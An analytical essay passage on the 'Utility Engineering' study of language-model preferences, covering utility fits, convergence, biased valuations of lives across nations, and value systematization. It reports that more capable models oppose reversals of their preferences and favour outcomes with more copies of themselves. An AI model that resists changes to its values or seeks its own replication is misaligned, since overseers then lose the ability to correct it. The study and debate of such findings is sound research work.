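In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compared the preferences of language models of different ability. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented the pairs in both orders because a model may tend to choose whichever option comes first. They measured ability mainly by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

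To see whether a model's choices fitted together, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ*ₓ* and a variance σ*ₓ*², which allows for some inconsistency. The model should then choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If a single set of these numbers predicts the model's choices across many pairs, the model is choosing much as an agent with a utility function would.

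The more capable models fitted this description better. They also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the figure for the largest models was below 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

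More capable models' preferences also resembled one another more closely, even across model families. Among these models, capability therefore helps predict stated preferences, which counts against the two being statistically independent. The resemblance also looks like evidence for convergence.

But Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that the models are alike because developers train them on overlapping text. If so, the models agree much as Japanese speakers agree on where to put the verb, because they learned from similar examples. Greater ability might help a model absorb the attitudes in its training text more accurately without moving it towards any goal that a differently trained mind would share.

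Some of the increase might come from less noise in the measurements rather than from any change in preferences. Suppose every model had the same preferences, but weak models often misread the questions. If half of the variation in weak models' measured utilities were noise, the correlation between two weak models' utilities would be about 0.5. If only a tenth were noise for strong models, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.9. The strong models would look much more alike even though ability had not changed their preferences. Researchers could estimate the noise by asking each model the same questions in different words and checking how consistent its answers were.

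The values the models shared give little support to the idea that intelligence leads to morality. The models had similar political leanings, and their choices implied that some people's lives were worth more than others'. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may say it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's.

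The exact exchange rates are less believable than the direction of the bias. The researchers assumed that the utility of *N* lives in a country is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. With *d* = 1.15 and *a* = 0.5, that is about 10. If *a* is 0.25 instead, it is about 100. A small bias in a model's answers can therefore produce a very large ratio, particularly if those answers depend little on the number of lives.

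### Resisting change, and valuing copies

The same study gives some evidence on whether minds protect their goals more as they become more capable, a premise that the human case could not support. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model liked those futures. More capable models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill would lead to the same pattern, because a future self with the opposite preference would probably bring about the outcome the present self likes less.

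But these are statements about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the statements do not show current models actively resisting attempts to change them. In another experiment, the team retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, based on profiles from American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to scenarios that were not in the training. As in the work on insecure code, researchers altered a model's apparent values without building a new kind of mind, though this time in a direction they chose.

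The researchers also looked for something like reproductive fitness. For each outcome in which an AI makes copies of itself, they calculated a score by multiplying the copies' similarity to the AI by how much the outcome would help them reproduce. Hamilton's rule similarly weights help to a relative by relatedness. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, with correlations above 50 per cent in some models.

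If this preliminary result holds up, it is the reverse of people's indifference to gene copies. Developers presumably never rewarded these models for reproducing, yet the models tended to choose outcomes with more copies of themselves. They may have learned from human writing that characters want to survive and leave something behind. Whatever the explanation, the result would show that a preference can appear in a mind without anything having selected for it.

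### Why preferences might become simpler

*Value systematization*, a forum essay, proposes how values could change as a mind becomes more capable. Scientists often replace separate beliefs with one simpler theory that covers them all, as when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. People sometimes do the same with values. A utilitarian may start with ordinary feelings about honesty, fairness and kindness, and come to see them all as ways of increasing welfare.

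An AI might do this too. In the essay's examples, an AI that values curiosity, better tools and stockpiled resources might come to value power over the world, which covers all three. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would ideally have wanted. The outcome depends on the AI's initial values and on how it balances simplicity against keeping its existing values. This fits Taylor's obliqueness thesis, since greater ability would change a mind's values without giving all minds the same ones.

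The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a trained AI would end up caring only about something like paperclips. Such a goal would be very simple, but the AI's earlier self would find it alien and would try not to acquire it. AIs may also have less need for simple values than humans do, because human brains have less room and learn from less data. These arguments concern how likely a paperclip maximiser is, not whether one is possible.

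In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so the paper doesn't test whether a model's values become simpler during training. Consistent preferences wouldn't show this either, because a mind can have perfectly consistent preferences about 500 unrelated things. To test it, researchers would need to save copies of one model throughout its training and check whether a few broad preferences gradually came to predict most of the narrow ones.

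### Separating ability from shared training

Researchers could test whether ability or shared text makes models' values more alike by training weak and strong models on each of two collections of text that reflect very different values. One might come mostly from writers who prize honour and loyalty, and the other from writers who prize comfort and independence. The invented similarity scores below show what each explanation predicts.

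| Pair of models | Weak models | Strong models, if ability draws values together | Strong models, if shared text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same collection | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained on different collections | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both explanations predict that strong models with the same training will agree, so only the pairs with different training can distinguish between the explanations. The experiment would be expensive because a strong model needs an enormous amount of text, and it would be hard to keep the values expressed in each collection out of the other.

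Even this would cover only a narrow range of minds, because the models in all these studies are neural networks that learned from human writing, mostly by similar methods. If the correlation between any two of the 23 models in *Utility Engineering* were 0.5, then by the formula applied earlier to eight billion people, the 23 would provide about as much information as two independent models. Developers have since released much more capable models, and a trend among the older ones may not have continued.

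A small and uniform sample is a much bigger problem for claims about convergence than for the possibility claim. The most informative case would be a highly capable AI trained only in simulated worlds, without any human writing. If it came to care about suffering, shared training text could not be the reason. But it would not understand a questionnaire, so researchers would have to infer its goals from its behavior.
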